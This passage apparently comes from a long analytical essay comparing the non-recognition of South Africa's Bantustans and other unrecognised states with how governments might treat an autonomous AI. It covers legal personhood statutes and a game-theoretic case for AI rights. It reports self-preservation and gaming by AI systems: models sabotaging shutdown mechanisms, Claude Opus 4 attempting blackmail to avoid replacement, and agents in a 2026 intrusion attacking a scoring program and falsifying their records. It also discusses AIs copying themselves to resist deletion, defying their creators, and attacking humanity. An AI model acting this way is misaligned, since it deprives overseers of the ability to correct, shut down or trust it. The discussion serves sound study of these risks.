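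In 1978, after a dispute over land, Transkei broke off diplomatic relations with South Africa, which had created it. But it depended on South African money and restored relations two years later. In February 1988 soldiers in Bophuthatswana overthrew President Lucas Mangope, and South African troops returned him to power the same day.

Outside South Africa, the homelands relied on unofficial contacts. Bophuthatswana opened a trade mission in Tel Aviv, although Israel had voted for Resolution 31/6 A. Taiwanese companies built factories in Ciskei. Botswana, which bordered Bophuthatswana, made informal arrangements for travellers without recognising the homeland. South Africa's ban on casinos did not apply in Bophuthatswana, so a South African company built the Sun City resort there and paid Frank Sinatra and other foreign stars to perform.

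### Why neither theory makes them states

The Bantustans fail two of Crawford's requirements. They were not independent, because they relied on South Africa for money and protection. They also owed their existence to a policy that denied the black majority self-determination. *International attitudes on the recognition of Transkei* argues more broadly that because apartheid breaches a peremptory norm and Transkei was a product of apartheid, its existence as a separate state "must also be illegal". This argument seems too broad, since many lawful states grew out of conquests and other wrongs. Crawford's narrower objection is enough, because the wrong was the separation itself, which took away people's share in the country they already belonged to.

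South Africa's consent did not fix this. Under Vidmar's rule, a new state needs no outside approval if its parent state consents. The rule gives the right result here only if the consent must come from a government that represents the people who are leaving.

The constitutive theory gives the same answer more quickly, because almost no one recognised the Bantustans. But South Africa did, so they would have been states in relation to South Africa, and Tshwete would have been a foreigner there in international law too, which was the aim of the policy. Kelsen could reply that South Africa had misapplied the legal conditions for statehood, but his theory provides no higher authority to correct the mistake.

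Courts have also disagreed about whether an unrecognised entity can meet the Montevideo criterion of capacity to enter into relations with other states. After the 1988 coup, Bophuthatswana prosecuted soldiers for treason. In *S v. Banda and Others* (1989), its court had to decide whether Bophuthatswana was a state, partly because treason might be possible only against a sovereign state. The court applied the declaratory theory and held that Bophuthatswana was a state.

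A British tax tribunal took the opposite view of Northern Cyprus, whose London staff claimed a tax exemption for agents of foreign states. In *Caglar v Billingham (Inspector of Taxes) and related appeals* (1996), the Special Commissioners held that the exemption covered only states that Britain recognised. They added that Northern Cyprus was not a state anyway, because it could not enter into relations with other states while only Turkey recognised it. This reasoning makes recognition part of a test of statehood that is supposed to work without it. The Bophuthatswana court avoided that mistake, but its judges held their posts under the government whose statehood they were assessing. Foreign governments would likewise have little reason to rely on a ruling by an AI-run island's own courts that the island was a state.

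### What the refusal achieved

Non-recognition probably hurt South Africa's Bantustan policy more than it hurt Mao or Smith, who mainly needed to control their own territory. The policy depended on persuading other governments that black South Africans were now citizens of other countries. Those governments refused to accept this, so they could go on holding South Africa responsible for denying black people the vote.

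The refusal may also have discouraged the six of the ten homelands that never took independence, since independence would have brought them no embassies, foreign loans or UN seat. It is hard to say how much recognition mattered to them, because there were other reasons to stay out. Mangosuthu Buthelezi, who led KwaZulu, opposed independence on principle, and a local uprising stopped KwaNdebele's planned independence in 1986.

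Non-recognition also made the homelands easier to abolish. The Constitutional Court of South Africa counted fourteen structures of government, including those of all ten homelands, that ceased to exist when the new constitution came into force on 27 April 1994. A statute had already restored South African citizenship to people from the four nominally independent homelands from 1 January. No foreign government had a treaty with Transkei to renegotiate or had promised to defend it. If fifty countries had recognised Transkei, its rulers could have demanded a say in whether it rejoined South Africa and asked those countries for support.

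One homeland, Bophuthatswana, still resisted. Its president, Mangope, refused to let it take part in the April election, and in March his civil servants and police rebelled. Armed white extremists came to support him, and dozens of people died. South Africa then told him it no longer recognised his presidency. It dismissed his cabinet and appointed two administrators, who suspended most of the constitution, according to *Mangope v. Van Der Walt and Another*. Losing South Africa's recognition ended his rule because South Africa also had an army nearby and paid for much of his government's spending.

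The refusal to recognise the homelands did much less for the people who lived in them. It did not restore their right to move around South Africa or give them a vote there. Few countries accepted homeland passports, and foreign governments that avoided the Bantustans also sent little aid to some of the poorest parts of South Africa. Between 1960 and 1983 the authorities forced about 3.5 million people from their homes, many of them into the homelands. Resistance inside South Africa, sanctions and the negotiations that followed ended the system. Non-recognition helped mainly by preserving the claim that homeland residents were still South Africans.

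### *GUR Corporation v Trust Bank of Africa*

Ciskei's government hired a company called GUR to build a hospital and two schools. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *GUR Corporation v. The Trust Bank of Africa* (1986) explains that a bank guaranteed up to $375,000 to Ciskei's public works department and took a $300,000 deposit from GUR as security. Ciskei demanded payment under the guarantee, and the dispute came before the High Court in London. Britain did not recognise Ciskei, so the court had to decide whether Ciskei's government could take part in the case.

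In 1966 the House of Lords treated the acts of East Germany, which Britain did not then recognise, as acts of the Soviet Union. Mr Justice Steyn, who heard the *GUR* case first, did not think he could follow that precedent for Ciskei. In a passage quoted in *Gur Corporation v Trust Bank of Africa*, he pointed out that in the earlier case the Foreign Office had expressly certified that the Soviet Union was entitled to govern East Germany. It had given no such certificate about South Africa and Ciskei.

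The Court of Appeal overruled him in July 1986. Its reasoning was roughly as follows:

1. The Foreign Office had certified that Britain did not recognise Ciskei as an independent state, and the courts had to accept this.
2. Ciskei's government therefore had no authority of its own in English law.
3. South Africa, which Britain did recognise, remained the sovereign there and had given that government its powers by statute.
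4. An English court could disregard the part of the statute that made Ciskei independent and still give effect to the transfer of powers.
5. Ciskei's government could therefore sue and be sued as a subordinate body of South Africa.

The fourth step is rather artificial, because the statute provided that South Africa would no longer exercise any authority over Ciskei, which is the opposite of delegating power to a subordinate. Ciskei obtained its hearing by being treated as part of South Africa, although it claimed to be independent. But the result was sensible, because otherwise a builder and a bank could not have settled an ordinary dispute over a hospital.

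This route requires a recognised sovereign that has granted the powers. Northern Cyprus could not use it in the same way, because Britain recognises the Republic of Cyprus as sovereign over the north of the island, and the Republic has delegated no powers to the Turkish Cypriot administration.

### An AI that acts through a state or company

An AI could gain access to courts in much the same way. If a ministry authorised an AI to run a port, a court could treat the AI's contracts as the ministry's and hear a dispute about them without deciding the AI's own legal status. For an AI without territory, a company could act in the ministry's place. This would also help people who dealt with the AI, because they would have someone to sue.

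The AI would still depend on its sponsor. Any money it won in court would belong to the ministry or company, and the sponsor could withdraw the AI's authority, as South Africa did with Mangope. An AI might reduce this risk by working through several companies in different countries.

An AI with its own territory might instead set up companies under its own laws. As the Special Commissioners explain, Britain separated the status of foreign companies from the recognition of states in 1991. British courts can accept a company from an unrecognised territory if that territory's courts apply a settled legal system. Companies from an AI-run island might therefore be able to sue in London, even though the island's government could not, if judges regarded its legal system as settled.

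### Independence as a way to avoid responsibility

A government might also create an AI entity and call it independent so that it could disown the AI's actions. It could give the AI computers, a budget and perhaps a small island. If the AI then attacked a rival's banks, the government could deny having any authority over it. South Africa could make a similar claim in September 1992, when Ciskei soldiers shot dead 28 people at a march by the African National Congress (ANC), the main black opposition movement. Under South African law the soldiers belonged to a foreign army, but South Africa had helped to build and pay for that army, and the ANC held it responsible.

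Refusing to recognise the AI entity would help victims, but they would still have to connect its acts to the government. If a statute had given the AI public powers, a court could follow the reasoning in *GUR*, ignore the clause that made the AI independent, and treat it as a subordinate body of the government. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles similarly make a state responsible for the acts of bodies that its law empowers to exercise public authority, even when they exceed their instructions.

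The case is harder if the government gave the AI only money and computers. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Nicaraguan rebels it had financed and trained, because it did not have effective control of the operations that led to them. The European Court of Human Rights applied a broader test to Northern Cyprus in *Loizidou v Turkey*. Turkey's troops gave it effective overall control there, the court found, so the applicant did not have to show that Turkey had directed each act of the local authorities.

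That case concerned human rights in occupied territory, and a court might not extend it to software. But something like the European approach would suit AI better. An agent that can pursue a broad goal for months does not need direction in each operation, so a strict test would let a government set the goal and deny responsibility for the results. Investigators could look for the kinds of evidence that counted against the Bantustans' independence, such as who paid for the AI's computing, who could retrain it, and whether the government had repaired or restarted it after a failure.

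A government could also use nominal independence to escape its duties to people. It might put an AI in charge of a poor region, declare the region independent and cut off the inhabitants' pensions and votes. Other governments could respond as they did to the Bantustans, by continuing to treat those people as citizens of the original state. The homelands suggest that this would preserve the inhabitants' claim on the original state without getting their pensions paid.

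Some creations also stop obeying their creators. Bantu Holomisa, an army officer who took power in Transkei in 1987, let the ANC and other banned movements operate there while South Africa was still paying much of his government's budget. An AI might similarly use its creator's computers while ignoring the creator's orders. The creator could then argue more convincingly that the AI's acts were not the creator's own, but it could still be liable for failing to take reasonable care, as Britain was over the *Alabama*. Other governments could avoid some of these arguments by refusing to deal with such an AI until its creator had accepted responsibility in writing for whatever the AI did, even after the creator lost control of it.

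## Would an AI seek recognition for its own sake?

Most claimants in these cases wanted recognition for what it would bring. The Confederacy hoped for foreign intervention, and Muzorewa's government in Rhodesia wanted an end to sanctions. But some philosophers and political scientists argue that people, and perhaps states, also want recognition for its own sake, because their sense of who they are depends on others. If an AI had this motive, refusing to recognize it might provoke it even if it had all the chips and money it needed. An AI without this motive might accept the practical benefits of recognition even if they weren't called recognition.

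### From Hegel to Honneth

In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel argued that a being becomes fully aware of itself only when another self-aware being acknowledges it. He imagined two such beings who meet and each demand acknowledgement without giving it. They fight, risking their lives to show that they care about more than staying alive, until one gives in and becomes the other's servant. But acknowledgement from someone the master regards as a tool cannot confirm his own worth, and only recognition between equals would satisfy either of them.

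Axel Honneth, a German social philosopher, turned this into a theory of social conflict in *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992). He distinguished three forms of recognition:

- Love, from family and close friends, gives people confidence in their own needs and feelings. Violence and abuse destroy it.
- Legal respect treats people as equals who can answer for their actions, and it supports their self-respect. Denying them rights undermines this.
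- Social esteem values what people contribute, and it supports their self-esteem. Contempt for their way of life undermines this.

Honneth argues that people who rebel against exclusion are often reacting to an injury as well as pursuing an interest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* discusses him alongside Charles Taylor and Nancy Fraser, whose theories also deal with how recognition shapes a person's identity. Unlike Honneth, Fraser locates the wrong in institutions that stop someone from taking part in social life as an equal, whether or not this damages anyone psychologically. Her account could cover an AI without feelings, but it would not explain why such an AI should care about recognition.

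### Thin and thick recognition between states

In 2003 the political scientist Alexander Wendt applied Hegel's idea to states and distinguished thin from thick recognition. An actor has thin recognition when others accept it as an independent legal subject with the same rights as everyone else. Thick recognition is respect for what makes the actor particular, such as its faith, achievements or rank as a great power. Recognition as a state is thin, since it would give an AI-run island the same status as Nauru. Thick recognition has no natural limit, so an AI that wanted it might keep making demands even after every state had recognized it.

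Wendt argued that the struggle for recognition would eventually produce a world state. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Others can kill or exploit an actor they do not recognise, so it resists them, both for safety and because it wants to count as a subject.
2. States compete for better weapons, which makes war more destructive and a refusal of recognition more costly.
3. When actors recognise each other, they begin to form a "we", at least with regard to the status they now share.
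4. The process ends only when a common authority protects the recognition of every person and group.

Erik Ringmar, another scholar of international relations, used the theory to explain why Sweden entered the Thirty Years' War in 1630. The Holy Roman Emperor had withheld the title of king from Gustavus Adolphus, whose Polish cousin also claimed the Swedish throne. In 1629 the emperor's side turned Swedish envoys away from peace talks at Lübeck. Ringmar argues that material interests cannot explain such a risky war, and that the Swedes were fighting to make Europe accept their country as a great power and Gustavus Adolphus as its rightful king. They already had a state, so they mostly wanted thick recognition.

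Sweden also had a more ordinary reason to fight, which was its security. The emperor's troops had reached the Baltic coast and besieged the port of Stralsund in 1628, and his general Albrecht von Wallenstein was trying to build a fleet. The insults mattered to Sweden's security too, because an emperor who denied that Gustavus Adolphus was king might have been planning to help replace him. A refusal to recognise an AI-run island would be ambiguous in the same way. It could offend the AI, if an AI can take offence, but it would also be a sign that the refusing government might feel free to attack.

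In a 2010 book on the causes of war, Thomas Lindemann argues more generally that leaders are more willing to fight when other states deny their image of themselves and their country, even if they stand to lose more than they gain. This is plausible for human leaders, who sometimes choose ruin over humiliation, but it is less useful for predicting how an AI system with a different psychology, or none, would behave.

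### Objections to the theory

States have no feelings apart from those of the people in them, so it is odd to describe a state as having a self that others can wound. A defender of the theory that states seek recognition for its own sake can reply that leaders who feel insulted, or an angry public, are enough to start a war. This reply probably works for states, but it depends on human psychology, which an AI may not share.

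Brian Greenhill objects to the third step of Wendt's argument. In *Recognition and Collective Identity Formation in International Politics* (2008), he accepts that there is support for the idea that recognition helps form an actor's own identity, but finds that much of the experimental work on group identity does not support the claim that it produces a larger identity covering both sides. The psychologist Henri Tajfel began this research by sorting British schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred. The boys gave more money to members of their own group, and often gave their group less than they could have in order to widen its lead over the other. Each group knew that the other existed and had equal standing, but they formed no shared identity. Without a mechanism by which recognition creates one, Greenhill argues, the theory does not predict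 any fundamental change in the international system. For the same reason, governments should not expect an AI to regard humans as part of its own community just because humans had recognised it.

The political theorist Eva Erman also draws on Hegel, but to criticise both legal theories of recognition. In a 2013 article she treats statehood as a normative status, which the participants in a practice attribute to one another and then hold one another to. On this view, the declaratory theory is wrong that statehood is a fact independent of the practice. The constitutive theory is also wrong that recognition creates the status, because a government that recognises a state already treats it as able to accept commitments, and so partly presupposes the status.

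If Erman is right, an AI's record of making and keeping agreements would matter more than any single declaration. But her account is less helpful when participants disagree about who belongs to the practice, as they do over Kosovo and Somaliland.

### What an AI would need for the theory to apply

An AI could take part in a struggle for recognition only if it had a continuing self, cared how others saw it, and could be harmed by their disregard.

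The continuing self might be the model's weights, a single run of the model, or the character it presents to users, and it is not obvious which. Deleting one of a thousand copies, for example, might end a run but leave the weights and the character untouched. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) treats self-awareness as a necessary condition of being a person and divides it into four abilities: knowing facts about oneself, knowing that they apply to oneself, learning about oneself by introspection, and judging and changing one's own goals. Ward found some evidence for the first three. Models trained to make risky choices, for example, could describe this tendency although nobody had described it to them. However, they did much worse than people on questions such as which model they were, and Ward knew of no test of the fourth ability.

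Caring about other people's opinions requires at least the ability to form beliefs about those opinions. Ward reports that language models sometimes do better than humans on tests of this ability, such as recognising a false belief or a faux pas, although small changes in wording can alter the results. That work predates the agents of 2026, which are probably better at it. But an AI could have this ability without caring what people think of it, just as a con artist tracks what his victim thinks of him without needing the victim's respect.

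Nobody has established whether AI systems can have experiences, so nobody can say whether disregard could hurt one in the way Honneth describes. Governments may not need to settle this. They could instead ask whether the AI would give up something valuable to avoid being disregarded, since that behaviour could lead to conflict.

### A test for telling the motives apart

An AI that met none of these conditions could still ask for recognition. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with money, computers and protection from attack, so an AI might want recognition only as a way to get them. Its requests could look exactly like those of an AI that wanted respect.

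One way to separate the motives is to offer the goods without the title. Suppose an AI values the goods at *G* and the title, for its own sake, at *T*. It expects to keep the goods with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> if it has the title and *p*<sub>0</sub> if it does not. The most it should be willing to give up for the title is then

*T* + (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)*G*.

For an AI with a purely instrumental motive, *T* is zero. It may still give up a lot for the title, because a title can make the goods harder to take away. A fair test would therefore have to make the goods equally secure with or without the title, for instance through binding contracts and deposits held by a third party. Suppose the AI could choose between 100,000 hours of computing a month without the title and 95,000 hours with it. If it chose the smaller amount, and the title had no other use, the title itself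 would be worth at least 5,000 hours a month to it.

A government could also offer an AI a private acknowledgement that it could never show to anyone or rely on in court. The acknowledgement would have no practical use, so an AI that gave something up to get it would presumably want that government's respect. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since an AI that wanted public honour would turn the offer down, as would one that wanted only the practical benefits of recognition.

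Human cases show how difficult it is to separate a desire for recognition itself from a desire for its benefits. The Taiwan Relations Act has given Taiwan many of the benefits of recognition in the United States since 1979 without formal recognition, yet Taiwan still gives aid to the few small countries that recognise it. Pride may be part of the reason, but those countries also speak for Taiwan at the United Nations and support its claim to be a state.

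An AI that understood the test could manipulate it. If humans tended to make concessions when an AI's dignity seemed injured, an AI that only wanted chips would have a reason to act injured. Small choices over months, in which the AI gave up something significant and had no sign that anyone was testing it, would be better evidence than one dramatic refusal.

### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

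Researchers have mostly tested whether AI models resist being switched off or replaced. These tests are relevant because an actor must care somewhat about continuing to exist before it can worry about its standing. *Existential Indifference* (2026) summarises the largest such experiment, in which the safety organisation Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The rate of resistance reached 97% even with explicit instructions not to interfere.

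The simplest explanation for the models' resistance to shutdown is that training had rewarded them for finishing tasks, and a shutdown would have stopped them from finishing. Palisade also found that models resisted more often when told they would never run again, which this explanation does not obviously cover. But the models had probably learned from many stories about machines facing permanent shutdown, and the machines in those stories usually resist.

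In a different experiment, published in 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies, where they discovered that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials in the main version. Some models tried blackmail even when they learned that the replacement would pursue the same goals. Blackmail in that case is harder to explain as a means of achieving those goals, though the scenario made it an unusually convenient way to avoid replacement.

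Migliarini and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler signs. As *Existential Indifference* describes their benchmark, a model decides whether a company should upgrade its software. In one version the model is the system already in use, and in the other it is the candidate to replace it. The researchers infer a self-preservation bias if the model invents switching costs when it is the incumbent but dismisses equivalent costs when it is the candidate. The design is clever because the model never has to say anything about wanting to survive. However, the "self" it protects is a role that the prompt has just assigned, which is very different from the continuing identity that Hegel or Honneth had in mind.

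*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper counts KEEP as a shutdown-avoiding response but says this does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective, motive or intention. It also cites work by Potter and colleagues (2026) on models that act to preserve another model. Such behaviour fits poorly with a motive centred on the individual self.

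All these experiments concern survival or replacement. None of them offers a model the benefits of recognition both with and without the title, so they cannot show whether it would value the title itself.

### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face provides evidence from agents pursuing aims nobody had approved. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

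They had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants and tag each agent with every reason it expressed.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
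| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring program or get its source code. METR did not have time to check the tags closely, so the exact numbers may be wrong, but no tag concerns the agents' standing with humans. A separate search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans to the misconduct around them, and none did. The analysts were not looking for a wish for recognition and might have missed a faint one, but a wish strong enough to drive the attack should have appeared somewhere in the agents' reasoning.

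The agents worked on ways to falsify their own records so that a failed attempt would look like a success. This suggests that they wanted the score whether or not they had earned it, and were not seeking recognition from the scorer, even though a passing score could be seen as a form of approval. Someone who wants respect for their ability gains little from respect for an ability they have faked, much as Hegel's master gains little from his servant's recognition.

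The agents' dealings with one another look a little more like recognition. Agents that discovered the shared message board expressed great excitement, and one said "We've found other agents!" Another offered credit to an agent whose notes it wanted. Some gave up their own runs in risky experiments that could help the rest. But many of those agents believed they had already lost any chance of passing, and one described its utility as "maybe already near zero". Agents also shared most discoveries without asking for anything in return, so the offer of credit may have been just a habit learned from human researchers.

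The sense of being a group appeared within hours among agents that ran on the same or similar models and faced similar tasks. This is closer to Tajfel's experiments with schoolboys than to Wendt's account, in which a common identity grows out of mutual recognition. If autonomous AIs behave the same way, they might cooperate readily with copies of themselves but be indifferent to what governments think of them.

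These agents were taking a test, and OpenAI had trained them to get high scores. An AI that had governed an island for ten years might develop other concerns, but the evidence so far fits an instrumental motive much better than a struggle for recognition.

### Why written demands are weak evidence

It is easy to get an AI to write that it wants respect, because language models learn from human writing, which includes declarations of independence, civil rights speeches and a century of stories about robots demanding their freedom. In a conversation about its own status, a model can draw on these without wanting anything.

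Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model wants recognition for its own sake. If it does, it would write a moving demand for recognition 90% of the time when someone raised the subject. If it does not, it would still write one 80% of the time, because such conversations usually lead to one. Reading the demand should raise the probability only from 5% to about 5.6%. These figures are invented, but the demand is weak evidence whenever models with and without the motive would write much the same thing.

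*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) describes an experiment in which 12 models responded to a neutral statement about shutdown on its own, after a fictional history of reasoning, and after a reminder that the model has no self, goals or continuity. Each model had ten trials in each condition, and a program scored the replies for emotional appeals, bargaining and protest. Only the text around the statement changed, so any difference in protest would have to come from that text.

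The same caution applies to denials. Developers often train models to say that they have no feelings or desires, so a model that denies any interest in its status may be repeating what its training rewarded.

Researchers could learn more by training a model on text without any demands for recognition, by humans or by fictional machines, and then testing whether it made them anyway. Removing every such passage would be difficult, since these demands appear throughout history, law and fiction. But if a model trained this way still gave up computing time for a title that brought it nothing else, it would be much harder to dismiss the demand as imitation.

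## Laws that deny AI legal personality, and the case for granting it

Domestic legal personality might give an AI many of the practical benefits of recognition without anyone treating it as a state. It is the capacity to own property, make contracts and go to court in a particular country. Every company registered in Idaho has it, but registration does not make a company a state or give it international legal personality. Four American states have passed laws that deny AI this domestic capacity, and these appear to be the only refusals of standing to AI already in law.

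### Four American statutes

Idaho was the first to pass such a law. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) states that AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". The governor signed the law in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and AI was not the state's main concern. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) recounts how Tammy Nichols, the state representative behind the law, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

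North Dakota passed a similar ban in April 2023. Its sponsor told Bloomberg Law that nobody could have anticipated how far AI had expanded over the previous year (*US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023). Utah followed in 2024 with *H.B. 249*, under which a governmental entity may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, land, bodies of water and several other things. Tennessee's law of April 2026 redefines "person" in the state's code to exclude AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

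By September 2026, lawmakers in twelve US states had introduced bills to deny AI legal personality, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March, but it has not become law. Bills in Ohio and Wisconsin went further and declared that AI systems are not sentient. A legislature's vote cannot settle whether a machine has experiences, although it can determine who may own property.

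*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* finds near-identical wording in many of the bills and almost no organised opposition to them. It lists motives including the religious belief that only humans bear the image of God, a reaction against legal rights for rivers, and concern for children who use chatbots. Some sponsors also fear that companies will blame their software for harm the companies caused. That fear is the best reason for the laws, because a company could otherwise assign its liabilities to an AI "person" with no money.

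### What the statutes leave open

The laws took nothing away from AI systems, which already lacked legal personality in these states. Their main effect, as AI Frontiers explains, is to stop judges from extending personality to AI through case law. Liebman notes that the Idaho and Utah statutes also bind agencies and lawmakers. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) claims that every such law closes the question permanently, but a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute.

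The laws also do not stop an AI from running a company. *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (Tennessee House Republicans, 2026) lists the appointment of AI chief executives among the reasons for the bill. The new definition may keep an AI from formally holding that post, but a human chief executive can still approve whatever the AI decides. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that the owners of an American limited liability company could write an agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, and then leave the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this.

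A state legislature also cannot decide whom the United States recognises. In *United States v. Pink* (1942), the Supreme Court held that New York could not apply its own policy against Soviet confiscations when this conflicted with the terms on which President Roosevelt had recognised the Soviet government. If a president recognised an AI-run island as a state, Utah's courts would therefore probably have to accept it as one, though they could still hold that the AI governing it was not a person.

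### If another country says yes

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked what a country would do if other countries recognised AIs as legal persons.

English law does not treat temples as legal persons, but in 1991 the English Court of Appeal let a ruined Hindu temple in Tamil Nadu claim a bronze statue of Shiva that had turned up in London, because the temple had legal personality under Indian law. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) likewise expects that if one state gave AI systems some kind of legal personality, other states would probably recognise it.

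A country that wanted to keep foreign AI persons out of its courts might therefore have to legislate. Utah's wording seems to exclude them, since it forbids recognising personality as well as granting it. Idaho's may not, because an AI that already had personality elsewhere would not need Idaho to grant it.

Without a common rule, the same AI could be a legal person in one country and a company's property in another. This resembles the relativity problem over statehood, but the consequences differ. Suppose an AI earned money as a legal person in one country and kept it in a bank in another. Courts in the second country might award the money, and the AI itself, to the developer.

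A worldwide ban on AI personality would avoid these conflicts if every country kept to it. But a small country could earn fees by registering AI persons, much as Liberia and Panama register foreign-owned ships. It might have few AI companies of its own and little reason to worry about the consequences. A ban would also be hard to impose on a country that an AI already governed.

An international charter could be looser. Its members might allow limited personality on agreed terms, such as insurance and a human who answers for the AI, and refuse to recognise any AI person that another country had created on easier terms. This would give a country that wanted AI business a reason to join. As with the European Community's conditions for recognising Yugoslavia's republics, the charter would work much less well if an important member departed from the agreed terms.

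Chesterman is more cautious. He thinks most legal systems could grant AI personality, but none has to and all should refrain for now. He would start by making code traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight and requiring financial security against harm. If those measures were not enough, lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI systems, with transparent limits on liability. For superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every domain, he considers responses ranging from a precautionary ban to aligning the systems with human norms.

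His main objection to personality is that it could let humans escape responsibility. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Commerce does not require personality either, because American law already enforces contracts that software makes on someone's behalf. These are good reasons to deny personality to a product with a solvent manufacturer, but they are weaker for an autonomous AI that has no owner a court can reach, since there may be nobody else to sue.

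### Salib and Goldstein's game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that giving AIs some rights would make humans safer. The case for granting personality therefore need not depend on whether AI deserves it. Salib and Goldstein model a game with two players, "humans" and "AIs". The AIs have goals that partly conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humans, within wide limits.

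Each player either attacks the other or leaves it alone. A human attack includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them, and an AI attack is anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

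Peace gives the highest total, but each player does better by attacking whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, fighting back yields 1,000 instead of 0. If the other side is peaceful, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein argue that existing law helps to produce it:

1. A company owns its AI and may delete it. An AI that shares 40% of the company's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%, so the company has a reason to switch.
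2. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, for example by copying itself elsewhere.
3. Governments would help the owner regain control, so the AI has a reason to disable them too.
4. Threatening to punish the AI does not deter it, because it already expects deletion.

The two sides cannot solve this problem by signing a peace contract, because if either side broke it and won, there might be no court left to enforce it and nobody left to sue.

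A ban on deleting AIs would not reliably help either. Humans could still make the AIs work for them, and in the model this can be stable if the AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. But suppose a successful one-sided attack is worth *W*, and humans leave the AIs a share *t* of it. The AIs obey only if *t* is more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. Humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone only if *W* − *t* is more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold only if *W* is above 4,000, so no share works if *W* is 3,999, although the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The ban would also require humans to give up something valuable, so the AIs might doubt that it would last.

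Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, hold property, and sue for injuries. An AI might supply a vaccine design in return for computing time. Courts can enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides gain from it. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack is worth, so both sides gain more by trading than by destroying each other.

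### How much trade would be enough?

Salib and Goldstein ignore that people, and perhaps AIs, value distant gains less than immediate ones. They suggest that allowing for this would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking still yields more. Very frequent trades would help, because the discount from one to the next would be smaller. But an AI that expected its developer to replace it next month would have little reason to wait for future profits.

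Trust is a further difficulty, because attack is still the best response to an attack. Suppose a lasting trading relationship is worth *C* to each side, and each believes the other will trade with probability *p*. If they must choose at the same time, trading is better only when

*pC* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1,000/(*C* − 4,000).

Each side has to be more than 99.9% sure that the other will choose trade when *C* is 5,001, but 10% is enough when *C* is 14,000. Trade therefore has to be worth far more than a successful attack before two wary players would choose it.

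Law might supply some of that trust. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law can act as a Schelling point, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to choose it. An AI could use a public grant of rights to predict what millions of judges, officials and companies were likely to do. The grant's value would depend on those people and companies continuing to accept it, just as a new state's standing depends in practice on acceptance by other states.

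Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is only suggestive for AI, since none of these groups could copy itself or expected to become vastly more powerful within a few years.

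### A power stronger than the courts

A court can make a company pay damages because the police are stronger than the company, but it could not do this to an AI that was stronger than the police. One might conclude that such an AI would accept legal rights when they were useful and ignore every judgment against it.

Salib and Goldstein partly concede this. Their model excludes any AI that could reliably overpower humanity, because such an AI might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. For weaker systems, they rely mainly on the value of future trade. An AI that refused to pay a judgment might lose customers and suppliers even if no bailiff could seize its computers.

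Strong states have both obeyed and defied international rulings. Britain paid the *Alabama* award in 1873, partly because it wanted better relations with the United States, although the arbitrators could not force it to pay. After the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, the United States refused to comply and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to do so. A powerful AI would likewise have a reason to obey a court only while it valued what it would lose by disobeying.

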